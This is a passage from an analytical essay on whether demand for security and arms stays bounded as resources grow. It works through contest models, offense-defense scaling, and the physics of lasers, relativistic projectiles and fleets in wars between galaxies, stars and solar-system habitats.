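*Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (Betto and Thomas, 2023) shows that equal rivals can expect to gain nothing from a contest in the extreme case of decisiveness, where the larger force always wins. Anarchy might not last under those conditions. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) concludes that it can persist only if decisiveness is low enough and the parties' incomes stay above the minimum they need to survive. Otherwise it may give way to a hierarchy, and having someone in charge would change the demand for arms.

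These costs can arise without any fighting. Skaperdas explains that parties usually have good reasons to divide the output peacefully, because war destroys some of it and most people dislike large gambles. But each party's share in a settlement depends partly on how it would do in a war, so both still arm. Laws and norms can greatly reduce the cost. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, attribute much of the variation in the costs of conflict to differences in legal protection, the strength of the state and culture.

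The constant arming share is the most worrying result here for anyone who hopes that abundance will bring safety, but it depends partly on the assumption that the chance of winning is set by the ratio of the two forces. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also describe a form in which it depends on the difference, so that ten extra tanks matter as much between armies of 10,000 as between armies of 100. Under this form, the same reasoning implies that rich parties keep a fixed amount for themselves and spend everything else on arms. In one example, each party keeps 10 units whether it starts with 100 or 100,000, so the arming share rises from 90 percent to 99.99 percent. The ratio form seems more plausible for very large forces, since a ten-tank advantage should matter less as armies grow, but Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of either form.

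The model also treats all output as a common pool, so it leaves out any advantage defenders might have over attackers. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show how to add one. Suppose each party keeps its own output unless its rival takes it, uses the same arms for attack and defense, and needs only k units of arms to have an even chance against one attacking unit. If d is 1, the arming share is 2k/(1 + 3k). This is 50 percent when k is 1, 17 percent when k is one-ninth, and 2 percent when k is 0.01. The share still doesn't fall as the parties grow richer, but a large enough defensive advantage makes it small.

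However, the cost may not rise steadily as attack gets easier. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Both do best when defense has a strong advantage, since a few arms are then enough to deter an attack. Welfare is lowest when offense has a moderate advantage, because deterrence takes many arms and any wars are large. A very strong offensive advantage makes war likely, but the war tends to be smaller and quicker. Low military spending could therefore mean either that states are safe or that they have no hope of defending themselves.

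Differences in wealth also change the result. Suppose d is 1, all output is again in one pot, and one party has 60 units and the other 40. Both spend 25 on arms, which is 42 percent of the richer party's resources and 63 percent of the poorer one's. Each then expects to receive 25. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer side has less to lose by giving up production, so it puts a larger share of its resources into fighting.

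This equality does not hold when the gap is large. If d is 1, the poorer party must have more than a third of the richer one's resources. If one party owns a galaxy of 100 billion stars and the other owns a single star, the model implies that the single-star owner does best by spending everything on arms. The galaxy owner responds by spending the output of about 316,000 stars, or three-millionths of its holdings, which leaves the single-star owner with about a one in 316,000 chance of winning the galaxy. That gamble is worth far more than one star on average, but few people who were content with a star would take it. The model treats a small chance of a galaxy as equivalent to a certain gain of many stars, whereas Drexler's logarithmic values would make the gamble very unattractive. The model therefore exaggerates how much people with satiable wants would fight, though not how much they might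 need to spend if someone attacked them.

### The lone defender

The defense cost ratio, k, also gives a direct test of whether a party could survive if everyone else attacked it. This is simple arithmetic, not a published model. Let the party hold a share s of all resources. Everyone else holds 1 − s, and if they spend all of it on attack, the party needs k(1 − s) for its defense. It can afford this if k(1 − s) is no more than s, so it is safe when

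s ≥ k/(1 + k)

A party needs half of all resources if k is 1, about 9 percent if k is 0.1, and about 1 percent if k is 0.01. A party exactly at the threshold would have to spend everything it owned to survive, so it would need more to live well during the siege. Growth in total resources doesn't help, because the formula contains only shares.

Suppose N parties hold equal shares and each wants to be able to stand alone against all the others. Each has 1/N of the total, so k can be at most 1/(N − 1). With ten parties, this is the one-ninth calculated earlier for Jervis's problem of several enemies. With 8 billion people, it is about 1 in 8 billion. Even a defensive advantage of a million to one, greater than any in military history, would be 8,000 times too small.

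An individual's property is secure without relying on anyone else's goodwill only if its owner could withstand 8 billion people joining forces against them, however unlikely that seems. A promise that each person can keep a star forever has to hold through any change in what the neighbors want, including changes millions of years from now. By the same calculation, if k is 0.01, at most 101 parties can be fully independent at once, however many galaxies they divide among themselves.

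Several of its assumptions are probably much harsher than reality. If the other 8 billion people spent only 1 percent of their resources on attack and the defender spent half of its own on defense, k could be fifty times higher, but still only about six in a billion. Distance could help more. If only 20 equal neighbors could reach the defender, k could be as high as 0.05. Alliances could also help, since ten equal blocs that reliably protected their own members would need a k of only one-ninth, the same as ten individuals. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that forming groups tends to reduce the severity of conflict, though members may then quarrel over the spoils.

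The change most favorable to the defender is to assume that attackers want to make a profit. Suppose the owner of one star spends a tenth of its output on defense, and k is 0.01. An attacker must then spend ten stars' worth of resources to capture one star, which is a loss even for the owner of a galaxy. In general, conquest is unprofitable when k is smaller than the fraction of resources the defender spends on defense, regardless of how many potential enemies there are or how wealthy they are.

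This protection depends on the attacker losing the resources it uses. Frederick Lanchester, an engineer who modeled battles during the First World War, described fights in which each side destroys enemies at a rate proportional to its own numbers. If the forces are R and G, with fighting effectiveness r and g, then dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR. R wins if rR² is larger than gG² and loses if it is smaller. *Exploring Fermi's Paradox Using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer, 2024) applies the equations to wars over planets. In its example, a force of 3,000 with effectiveness 0.1 loses to a force of 2,000 with effectiveness 0.3, and the winners have 1,000 left.

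Under Lanchester's equations, a force's strength grows with the square of its size, so an attacker with overwhelming force can win with few losses. In the one-star example, an attacker that sends ten stars' worth of force, just enough to match the defense, loses all of it. An attacker that sends 100 stars' worth loses only about half a star's worth, captures a whole star, and can use the surviving fleet again. Great wealth therefore becomes dangerous again if weapons survive the attack, but not if they are single-use missiles. An attacker might also want something other than profit, such as removing a possible future threat or punishing people it hates.

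A defender doesn't always want complete protection either. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) analyzes a defender that invests first and an attacker that then chooses its best response. The defender minimizes the cost of its defenses plus its expected losses. Enough investment may remove the attacker's incentive entirely, but that much investment can cost more than the losses it would prevent. The best amount of defense is finite, as in the argument from certainty. A defender that would rather lose a star than spend nine-tenths of its output on guarding it would buy less defense than the lone-defender formula requires.

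### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

k has been fixed so far, but it could change as forces grow. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, use roughly the inverse of k, dividing the attacker's cost by the defender's. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that this ratio can depend on how much the defender has spent. If it takes a $3 million attack to overcome a $1 million defense, it may take more or less than $6 million to overcome a $2 million one.

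A wall along half a border, for example, does little good because the attacker can go around it. Extending it along the whole border doubles its length but more than doubles its value. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the border with Belgium, partly because of cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defenders would have done better if both sides had spent twice as much.

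Their invasion model illustrates the same point numerically. An attacker can strike any of N places along a front, and the defender doesn't know which. Congestion limits how much force either side can usefully put in one place, and the attacker needs B times the defender's local force to break through. The defender therefore spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates on as many places as it can fill. Their main example has ten places, a maximum force of one unit at each, and a B of 2.

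A second model concerns software flaws that the attacker finds before the defender does. Each side finds a random selection of the flaws, and the defender repairs the ones it finds. If there are N flaws in all and the two sides put in effort A and D, neither more than N, the attacker can expect to find A × (N − D)/N usable flaws. The table shows what happens in both models when the two sides invest equally:

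| Investment by each side | Force that breaks through | Usable flaws the attacker finds, out of ten |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides' resources grow, attackers benefit first because they can exploit gaps in the defense, and defenders benefit later as those gaps close. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They expect it wherever defenders can eventually cover every route of attack and fully covering a route is enough to block it. The Normandy landings illustrate both phases. The Allies used deception to make Germany spread its troops over many possible landing sites, and one of the beaches they chose was already congested. If both sides had had much smaller forces, the Allies might not have been able to land enough troops to achieve their aims. Germany might have held every plausible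 beach if both forces had been much larger.

The end of the curve matters most for whether demand is unbounded. In the invasion example, a defender with five units can put half a unit at every place. The attacker can fit only one unit at each, which is not enough to break through, so the defender is safe from an attacker of any size. The amount needed is N times the maximum local force, divided by B, and does not depend on the attacker's wealth. In such a setting, security is a satiable need, like housing, rather than a relative one. An owner who acquired more territory would need more forces to cover a longer front, but a neighbor's growth would not increase the amount needed.

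Missile defense probably works differently. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a ship that fires D interceptors at A incoming missiles. If each interceptor has a probability P of stopping its target, and each missile that gets through has a probability Q of hitting the ship, the expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose P is 0.9, Q is 1, and the ship fires two interceptors at each missile. Then 100 missiles produce one expected hit and 10,000 produce 100, even though the ratio of interceptors to missiles is the same. To keep expected hits at one, the ship would have to increase its interceptors from 200 to 40,000, or four for each missile. If interceptors and missiles cost the same, k would rise from 2 to 4. Enough interceptors might in principle form a solid wall around the ship, but they would probably interfere with or destroy one another first. Garfinkel and Dafoe think a wall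 of defensive drones is more plausible, since drones can hover, coordinate and stop several attackers in turn.

The software model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. In practice, defenders could maintain full coverage only by finding flaws faster than programmers create them. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a cyber conflict in which attackers' AI both strengthens attacks and makes existing defenses less effective. The second effect does more damage when the defender has invested more, because there is more defense to erode. A defender could therefore begin with an advantage and lose it as both sides spend more, the reverse of the pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe expect.

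*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that an attacker who spends something will have the advantage over a defender who spends nothing, whatever the models predict for large investments on both sides. Even a fully covered front may protect against only one kind of harm. For example, a star system might be easy to destroy even if no army could occupy it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that no single balance covers everything people might care about, since attackers can seek to cause damage or to coerce as well as to win outright.

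### Growing amounts and large shares

The models disagree about what happens to security spending when all parties grow richer at the same rate:

| Model | Amount spent on security | Share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Richardson, fatigue outweighs reaction | Settles at a fixed level | Falls toward zero |
| Richardson, reaction outweighs fatigue | Grows without limit | Falls if the economy grows faster than the race; otherwise rises until something stops it |
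| Contest, ratio of forces decides | Grows in proportion to resources | Stays at d/(1 + d) for two equal parties |
| Contest, difference in forces decides | Grows by almost all of any new wealth | Rises toward 100% |
| Lone defender against everyone | Grows in proportion to resources | Stays the same, but may exceed what the party has |
| Front that the defender can fully cover | Stops at a fixed level if the front does not grow | Falls toward zero |
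| Missile defense with leaky interceptors | Grows faster than the attack | Rises slowly |

In these models, the amount of resources devoted to arms commonly grows without limit, and this is often harmless. In the contest with a hundredfold defensive advantage, arms never take more than 2 percent of each party's resources, which the generous-share proposal could easily accommodate. With ten equal parties, no defensive advantage and a decisiveness of 1, arms take 90 percent, and further growth in resources never lowers that share. The shares differ because of the number of rivals and how well force works against a prepared defender, neither of which depends on total resources.

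## War between galaxies and between stars

How well force works in space depends largely on distance. An attacker has to send energy or matter across that distance and aim it using old information, while the defender has all its industry nearby. Several writers have used known physics to work out how much this helps the defender, and whether the defense cost ratio, k, would be low enough for the owners of galaxies to stop fearing each other.

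In the fullest analysis, *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Millidge (2025) imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light-years apart. Each galaxy has a civilization that uses most of the galaxy's energy. The two civilizations are about equally strong, both have invented everything worth inventing, and nothing travels faster than light. Millidge concludes that defense has a fairly strong advantage, and that an attacker would probably spend more on the war than the captured galaxy was worth. Wiblin, of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, presented the argument to a wider audience in a 2026 video. Some of the numbers are wrong, one by a factor of about 10,000, but most of the argument still holds after they are corrected.

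### Lasers

A galaxy-scale civilization could turn starlight into laser beams and aim them all at one target. Millidge estimates their combined power at about 10³⁵ watts, the output of 250 million Suns. The target would get no warning, because the first light to reach it would be the attack.

Blowing Earth apart so that the pieces never fall back together takes about 2 × 10³² joules. Millidge writes that the beam could do this in 10 microseconds, and Wiblin says a few microseconds. Dividing the energy by the beam's power gives about 2 milliseconds, which is at least 200 times longer but still too short for anyone on Earth to react.

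The error about focus is more serious. Millidge expects lasers with apertures thousands of kilometers wide to hit spots a few hundred kilometers in radius. But light spreads out as it travels, and the smallest possible spot has a radius of

r = 1.22 × λ × L / D

where λ is the wavelength, L is the distance and D is the width of the aperture. With a wavelength of 1 micrometer, an aperture of 10,000 kilometers gives a spot about 3 million kilometers in radius at the distance of Andromeda. A 300-kilometer spot would need an aperture 96 million kilometers wide, or about 0.64 times the distance from Earth to the Sun. A galaxy-scale civilization might manage that with many separate lasers, but it would have to keep them in step to within a fraction of a wavelength.

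Only about five millionths of the wide beam would hit Earth, but that would be enough to blow the planet apart in about eight minutes.

The beam's main weakness is that it is hard to aim. The attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Millidge thinks the orbits of stars and planets are predictable enough that this doesn't matter, but a habitat that changes course at random could be anywhere in a large region by the time the beam arrives.

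The attacker could widen the beam to cover everywhere the habitat might be, so the habitat must be able to wander far enough that the widened beam is too weak to harm it. A 10³⁵-watt beam spread over a circle half a light-year in radius is no brighter than sunlight on Earth. A free-floating habitat could drift that far from its expected position in 5 million years by changing its velocity by 31 meters per second, about the speed of a car on a highway. If the attacker became 100 times more powerful, the habitat would have to move ten times as fast. Safety from lasers is therefore a relative need, but at this distance meeting it would take very few resources in either case.

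Sweeping the beam across the whole galaxy would not work well either. Melting a meter of steel takes about 10¹⁰ joules per square meter. A galaxy 100,000 light-years across, seen face-on, has an area of about 7 × 10⁴¹ square meters, so delivering that much energy to every square meter would take a 10³⁵-watt beam more than two billion years. In that time, habitats could drift into areas the beam had already covered.

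Millidge also suggests sheltering vital equipment behind a black hole. It is doubtful that this would work, because a black hole's gravity bends passing light toward the line directly behind it and could concentrate a wide beam there.

### Relativistic projectiles

A relativistic projectile destroys its target by hitting it at a large fraction of the speed of light. Korhonen (2013) calculates in *MAD with aliens?* that one metric ton moving at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 billion tons of TNT, about half the yield of the world's nuclear weapons. At 90 percent of the speed of light, the speed in Millidge's main example, the same mass carries as much as about 28 billion tons.

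Projectiles can hit moving targets because they can carry sensors and thrusters. Millidge imagines them mapping the defender's galaxy over the final 10,000 to 100,000 years of flight, choosing targets, and splitting into many smaller warheads near the end.

A defender could have warning of these projectiles, however. At 90 percent of the speed of light, a projectile from Andromeda takes 2.78 million years to arrive, while the light from its launch takes 2.5 million. A defender that saw the launch would have about 278,000 years to prepare, slightly more than the 250,000 that Millidge and Wiblin give. The defender might miss the launch amid the other activity of an industrial galaxy, and a cold, dark object is hard to see in intergalactic space. The projectile would be easier to see once it reached the defender's galaxy. A formula in Sandberg's *Space races* (2018), a report on how fast a civilization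 could settle the universe, implies that ordinary interstellar gas would heat a one-meter cube traveling at 87 percent of the speed of light to about 330°C, hot enough to glow in the infrared.

The defender doesn't have to destroy a projectile, only make it miss. Suppose a one-ton projectile is approaching a habitat 10 kilometers wide at 90 percent of the speed of light, and a defensive laser hits it one light-hour away:

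1. The projectile will arrive in 4,000 seconds. To miss by 100 kilometers, it needs a sideways speed of 25 meters per second.
2. An object at this speed is 2.3 times as hard to push sideways as it would be at rest, so the push must supply about 57,000 kilogram-meters per second of momentum.
3. If the laser boils material off one side and the vapor leaves at 5 kilometers per second, about 12 kilograms of vapor will provide this push.
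4. Producing the vapor takes 200 to 300 million joules. Accelerating the projectile took at least 1.2 × 10²⁰.

Even if only a thousandth of the laser's energy did useful work, the attacker would have used hundreds of millions of times more energy than the defender. Millidge's case for defense depends heavily on this difference.

Late detection makes the defender's task harder. A projectile this fast follows close behind its own light, so a defender that first noticed it one light-hour away would have 400 seconds left. A laser fired at once would meet the projectile 210 seconds before impact, and would have to push it sideways 19 times as fast as a laser that reached it one light-hour away. The projectile could also steer back on course, so the defender would have to blind its sensors or keep pushing until the projectile ran out of fuel.

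The number of projectiles may also matter more than the energy available to each side. An attacker could make a billion one-ton projectiles from an asteroid about a kilometer wide and, with perfect efficiency, launch them with five minutes of the Sun's output. Millidge thinks a laser system powered by one star could plausibly deal with hundreds or thousands of projectiles per second. At 1,000 per second, a billion would take more than eleven days, and a well-timed wave would arrive over a shorter period than that. The defender could build more lasers, but the outcome would then depend on how many objects each side could launch, track and hit, and nobody has good estimates of the resources this would take. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of missile defense, even a small failure rate meant that larger attacks did more damage, and the same could happen here.

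### Invasion fleets

Lasers and projectiles can destroy a civilization's property, but an attacker that wants to own the galaxy has to slow something down enough to land there. Sandberg calculates how much a ship must weigh, compared with its payload, to brake from a given speed. A perfect rocket that turned all its fuel into light would have to weigh 3.7 times as much as its payload to stop from 87 percent of the speed of light. By the same formula, a fusion rocket would have to weigh about 64,000 times as much as its payload to stop from that speed, or about 100 times as much to stop from half the speed of light.

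A perfect rocket that had to both speed up and brake would need 3.7 × 3.7, or about 14 times the payload. Wiblin underestimates this by describing the braking equipment as roughly equal to the equipment for speeding up. Lasers at home could provide the initial push, but the ship would still have to brake on its own. A magnetic sail could slow it without fuel by dragging against thin gas, though Millidge points out that this drag would give off radiation the defender could see.

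Braking with rockets would be even more conspicuous, because the exhaust would point toward the defender and a large fleet would have to burn its engines for thousands of years. The survivors would then face an enemy with a whole galaxy's industry, while their own supplies were millions of years away.

Millidge therefore expects an invasion only after a long bombardment. The attacker would send small self-replicating probes to hide in the wreckage, build factories and eventually make their own lasers. The probes could aim these lasers from inside the galaxy, using information hundreds or thousands of years old instead of millions. To prevent this, the defender would have to track any significant use of matter or energy across its galaxy, including during the bombardment.

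This affects whether conquest could gain more resources than it uses. Under Lanchester's equations, a rich attacker can take territory using few resources if most of its force survives to fight again. Between galaxies, the most effective weapons are projectiles and lasers, and neither the projectiles nor the laser energy can be recovered. Fleets might survive, but they are the least effective weapons. Sandberg adds that a defender able to turn matter into energy could destroy its own resources before an invader took them. That would deter an attacker that wanted the resources, but not one that wanted the defender dead.

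### What it costs to be hard to hit

Millidge's result holds only for a defender that has rebuilt its galaxy for war. The defender would take the hydrogen out of its stars and distribute it among billions of habitats, which would use it as fusion fuel and change course at random, making them hard to hit. Anything that had to stay in one place, such as a power station around a large black hole, would be expendable. The defender would also keep spare factories cold and hidden, along with weapons for striking back.

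The changes of course take few resources, but spreading out may have significant drawbacks. Collecting light near a star is more efficient than removing the star's fuel and burning it elsewhere. Large-scale computation would also become slower. A signal crosses a computer 10,000 kilometers wide in a thirtieth of a second, but takes nearly six days to cross a network a thousand times as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun. Any calculation that needed constant communication between all its parts would run about 15 million times slower on the network.

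A civilization can't put this off until it sees an enemy, because a laser beam arrives without warning. It has to accept the slower minds and less efficient power in peacetime, perhaps for billions of years, even if nobody ever attacks.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar concern in a comment on a 2025 talk by the philosopher Carlsmith. Greenblatt's considered guess was that defense had perhaps an 80 percent chance of dominating in most respects, because whoever reached distant resources first could hold them by devoting a small fraction to defense. Greenblatt thought one major counterargument was that the most efficient megastructures might be too slow to dodge attacks, in which case defenders would have to do without them, a large sacrifice that is easy to overlook.

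If fixed structures were twice as productive as mobile ones, for example, a civilization that stayed mobile for safety would give up half of what it could otherwise have. That share would be very large, but it would not keep rising as rivals grew. The need to stay mobile would also make the generous-share proposal less attractive, because someone who received a star and wanted to live on a planet beside it would own one of the easiest targets in the galaxy.

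### Neighboring stars and unequal rivals

Most of the parties that might fear one another after settlement from Earth would live much closer together than the Milky Way and Andromeda. Millidge thinks that attack and defense are much more finely balanced between neighboring star systems, with defense keeping only a small advantage. The table compares the two distances, with the attacker in the neighboring system using the whole output of one Sun-like star:

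| | Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years | Neighboring star, 5 light-years |
|---|---:|---:|
| Age of the attacker's information when a laser hits | 5 million years | 10 years |
| Aperture needed for a spot 300 km in radius | 96 million km | 190 km |
| Change of velocity needed to make a laser no brighter than sunlight | 31 m/s every 5 million years | About 1 km/s every 10 years |
| Warning of a projectile at 90% of the speed of light, if the defender sees the launch | 278,000 years | Less than 7 months |

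A small habitat with a good engine could probably keep dodging its neighbor's attacks, but a large structure might not be able to. A planet certainly couldn't, and one star's full energy output could blow Earth apart in about a week.

With lasers, an attacker's danger would grow more slowly than its wealth, because most of a richer attacker's stars would have to be farther away. At the density of stars near the Sun, an empire of a million stars surrounding the defender would reach out about 390 light-years. Its lasers would be nearly 300 light-years away on average, so the information used to aim a beam would be about 600 years old when the beam arrived. To dodge, a habitat would need to change its velocity by about 17 kilometers per second over those six centuries, a smaller change per year than it would need to dodge the lasers of one close neighbor. Wealth would help the attacker more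 with projectiles, because an empire could launch them from a million systems and time them to arrive together, while the defender would have the lasers of only one system.

The assumption that both sides are equally advanced may also be wrong. Kurzgesagt, a science video channel, suggests that a species like ours that evolved 0.1 percent earlier might have a technological lead as large as the gap between steam engines and supercomputers. Such a lead would disappear once both sides reached the limits of technology, as Millidge assumes they have. Before then, it could be decisive, and the weaker side might not know which weapons to prepare for.

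Humanity is an extreme example of the unprepared defender. It lives on one planet with an easily predicted orbit, and Wiblin notes that any galaxy-scale civilization in range could probably destroy everything on it. Earth has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years and nobody has destroyed that life, which is some evidence that no such civilization is both nearby and hostile. We can't infer from this how future settlers from Earth will treat one another.

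The analysis also covers only physical attack, leaving out espionage, diplomacy and coalitions. Millidge assumes that each galaxy acts roughly as a single agent, but a galaxy divided among thousands of factions would have some attackers already inside its defenses.

### Deterrence between the stars

A party that can't block an attack may still be able to make one too dangerous to attempt. Korhonen applies the logic of nuclear deterrence to a civilization that considers destroying another simply because it might become a threat. To escape punishment, the attacker has to find everything that matters, hit it hard enough, destroy the victim's ability ever to retaliate, and avoid provoking anyone else who finds out. If these four conditions are independent, the chance of punishment is

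P = 1 − (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄)

An attacker that was 95 percent sure of each condition would still face an 18.5 percent chance of punishment. At 90 percent, the chance would be about 34 percent. The conditions may not be independent, though, because good intelligence would improve the odds of several at once. If all the conditions held or failed together, the attacker with 95 percent confidence would face only a 5 percent chance. Korhonen asks whether an attacker could be that confident about a civilization it had seen only from light-years away.

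The speed of light limits what an attacker can know. Even if a million civilizations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbors would be about 200 light-years apart, and at least 400 years would pass between the events an attacker observed and the arrival of its weapons. In that time the victim might have settled other systems or built weapons of its own.

Survivors would also be a problem for the attacker. Korhonen writes that 5,000 people whose numbers grew by 1 percent a year could become seven billion in a little over 700 years. At that rate it would actually take about 1,400 years, and 700 years would require growth of 2 percent. Both periods are short for an attacker that wanted permanent safety, and the attack would have given the survivors a reason to strike back.

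Korhonen suggests, based on studies of nuclear strategy, that a threat to destroy between 1 and 10 percent of what an attacker has may be enough to deter it. Rivals of similar size could probably make such threats. The owner of one star could not threaten the owner of a galaxy in this way, since 1 percent of 100 billion stars is a billion stars. But if the attacker only wanted to gain one star, the small owner might need to threaten just a few stars' worth of damage for the attacker to expect to lose more than it gained.

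Deterrence could also sustain suspicion. Korhonen points out that any ship fast enough to travel between stars in a reasonable time is a weapon of mass destruction, so even a scientific probe could look like an attack. Peaceful intentions are hard to verify across interstellar distances, and Jervis called this situation doubly dangerous when offense also has the advantage.

### The race to settle first

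If whoever settles a galaxy can easily defend it, the most important contest is over who arrives first. Wiblin expects a land grab, lasting perhaps a few million years, that determines who owns what almost permanently. Strong defenses would make the universe more peaceful after the land grab, but they would also give every party a reason to hurry before it ends. Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), a blog, describes a race between Eudaimonians, who turn star systems into happy lives, and Locusts, who care only about expanding quickly. The Eudaimonians' share of the universe depends on how far ahead the Locusts can get by giving up everything but speed.

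Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, argues that competition to colonize space could consume a great deal of resources. In his model, unclaimed systems belong to whoever lands first, and each colony grows for a while before launching probes toward new systems. At the very front of the expansion, each colony ends up launching only enough probes for one, on average, to survive the trip. If more survived, some colonists could sacrifice some of their growth in numbers to travel faster or leave sooner, and they would become the new front. This would continue until colonists at the front had no growth left to sacrifice.

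This outcome can arise in the model even if nobody wants it. Colonists who spend their resources on anything other than speed fall behind, so only those who put nearly everything into speed remain at the front. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson similarly describes probes becoming faster and riskier in order to reach virgin territory first.

Sandberg disputes how much the race would use up. The selection effect in Hanson's model needs many generations of colonies making fairly short trips, whereas an advanced civilization could send probes directly to distant galaxies. Dust and heating also limit how fast a probe can usefully go, so using more resources to go faster eventually achieves little. By Sandberg's formula, the mass of one solar system, converted perfectly into probes and energy, would be enough to send about 54,000 metric tons toward each of 10²² stars at 96 percent of the speed of light.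 Sandberg's report gives a figure ten times lower, apparently because of an arithmetic error. On these assumptions, colonizers would use a tiny fraction of the resources they gained.

The race could still be very unequal. Sandberg considers two groups that start from the same place at the same time and can see each other's plans. The richer group can send the same probes to the same places slightly faster, and so claim everything. This is much harsher than Drexler's choice between half of all resources and 90 percent, because a party that starts with 49 percent could end up with nothing. The richer group's advantage shrinks once both groups' probes reach the practical speed limit, because the outcome then depends partly on luck.

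A poorer group could also defeat a richer rival with good strategy. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources sends probes directly to a destination 200 light-years away, which they reach after about 240 years. The poorer group's probes would take about 360 years by the direct route. But it can get there first if it begins by spending between 7 and 40 years gathering resources from nearby stars, and with the best timing it arrives after about 214 years. A group might do better to improve its engines than to leave at once, because over a billion light-years, a probe traveling close to the speed of light saves a year by going one part in a billion faster.

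The settlement race could therefore create an intense but temporary demand for resources. While some galaxies remain unclaimed, a party with modest wants may devote almost all its resources to keeping up, because it fears what its rivals will own later. Once the galaxies are claimed, it can use far fewer resources if defense takes as few as Millidge thinks. An agreement to divide the galaxies before anyone leaves would remove much of the reason to hurry, but it would be very hard to enforce once the probes were on their way.

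### Attacks that distance does not stop

Distance helps a defender because beams miss, projectiles take time and invaders have to slow down. These advantages don't help against a disaster that spreads by itself. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) lists several that might destroy a galactic civilization, including self-replicating machines and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact.

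Vacuum decay is the clearest case. According to some theories, empty space may not be in its most stable state. If so, enough energy concentrated in a small enough place might tip it into a more stable one, creating a bubble that would expand at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. The victims would get no warning, and moving their habitats at random would not save them. Stone guesses there is a 50 percent chance that vacuum decay is possible at all. Greenblatt puts the chance that someone could deliberately cause it at around 40 percent, citing the views of well-informed people.

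Settling more stars creates more places where someone might start such a disaster. Suppose 100 billion independent systems each have a one in a trillion chance per century of triggering vacuum decay. The chance that at least one does so is about 10 percent in the first century and 63 percent over a thousand years. Stone concludes that over long enough periods the disaster becomes practically certain.

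That conclusion holds only if the risk stays above some fixed level. If the risk halved every century, the total chance over all time would be only about 18 percent. The risk could plausibly fall if civilizations become wiser or find a reliable way to prevent the experiment, but this is much less plausible if billions of independent societies keep changing in different directions.

Vacuum decay would be useless for conquest because it would leave nothing to own, so Greenblatt treats it separately from the question of whether defense dominates. Someone might still use it for blackmail or set it off by accident. Stone thinks the most likely motive for using it would be a wish to end terrible suffering across a galaxy. Stone also predicts that conflicts between star systems will eventually favor offense, because destructive power will outgrow any defense. This conflicts less with Millidge's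 view than it seems to, since a galaxy could be nearly impossible to conquer and still be easy to destroy.

One reader of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* suggested that probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light could keep some part of civilization safe. A bubble expanding at the speed of light would eventually catch the probes, unless the expansion of the universe had already carried them beyond its reach. Settlers that far away could survive, but everyone left behind would still be exposed.

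More resources would not solve this problem, because the owner of a thousand galaxies would be no better protected from the disaster than the owner of one star. Both would be safe only if nobody else within reach set it off. Stone therefore calls for a government that spreads at least as fast as settlers do, knows every way to cause a galaxy-wide catastrophe, and can observe and stop anyone who tries. One option would be to place a nightwatchman AI, a superintelligence that enforces a short list of prohibitions, in every settled star system. A reader of another copy of the essay replied that superintelligence would probably control the colonized regions before such catastrophes became a danger. Stone answered that the first ships might leave before then, and that their passengers might resist being governed by an AI when later ships caught up with them.

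Their resistance would be understandable. To stop every forbidden experiment, an enforcer would need to be able to monitor every system and overpower whoever lived there, so people would have to be convinced that it would never turn on them before they accepted it for their safety.

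## Attack and defense within the solar system

Great distances may protect the owners of galaxies from each other, but everyone alive when transformative AI arrives will live on or near Earth. If one party can dominate the rest before anyone else leaves, strong interstellar defenses will protect only that party.

### How much distance helps

In *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, an interview with Wiblin, Sandberg argued that spreading out makes people safer but that Earth orbit is dangerous. A missile fired at Mars would take months to arrive, and the target could move in the meantime. In Earth orbit everything is close together and moving fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are serious threats. Sandberg concluded that "war looks unlikely on some size scales but not on others", and thought it would be hard for several warring parties to share one solar system.

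A laser beam, however, gives no warning even at the distance of Mars. The table compares a laser with a missile traveling at 30 kilometers per second. The last column assumes the target is a habitat that can accelerate in a random direction at a thousandth of Earth's gravity.

| Distance from the attacker | Missile's travel time | Age of the attacker's information when a laser hits | How far the habitat can shift in that time |
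|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low orbit, 1,000 km | 33 seconds | 0.007 seconds | Less than 0.001 mm |
| The Moon | 3.6 hours | 2.6 seconds | 3 cm |
| Mars, on average | 87 days | 25 minutes | 11 km |
| Neptune | 4.8 years | 8 hours | 4,500 km |

Dodging a laser is useless in low orbit and near the Moon. At the distance of Mars, a dodging habitat could be anywhere in a circle 11 kilometers in radius by the time the beam arrives. But an attacker with a thousand times the power humanity now controls could widen the beam to cover the whole circle and still melt a meter of steel in less than six minutes. At the distance of Neptune, the same attacker would have to widen the beam so much that it would be dimmer than sunlight on Earth. An attacker using the Sun's entire output, however, could destroy a habitat there almost at once.

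Sandberg's argument therefore works well for missiles, but it works for lasers only while the attacker's industry is small. The distance needed for safety grows with the attacker's power, and the solar system has limited room. Planets can't dodge, although equipment buried deep inside them would be harder to destroy.

### Interceptors in orbit

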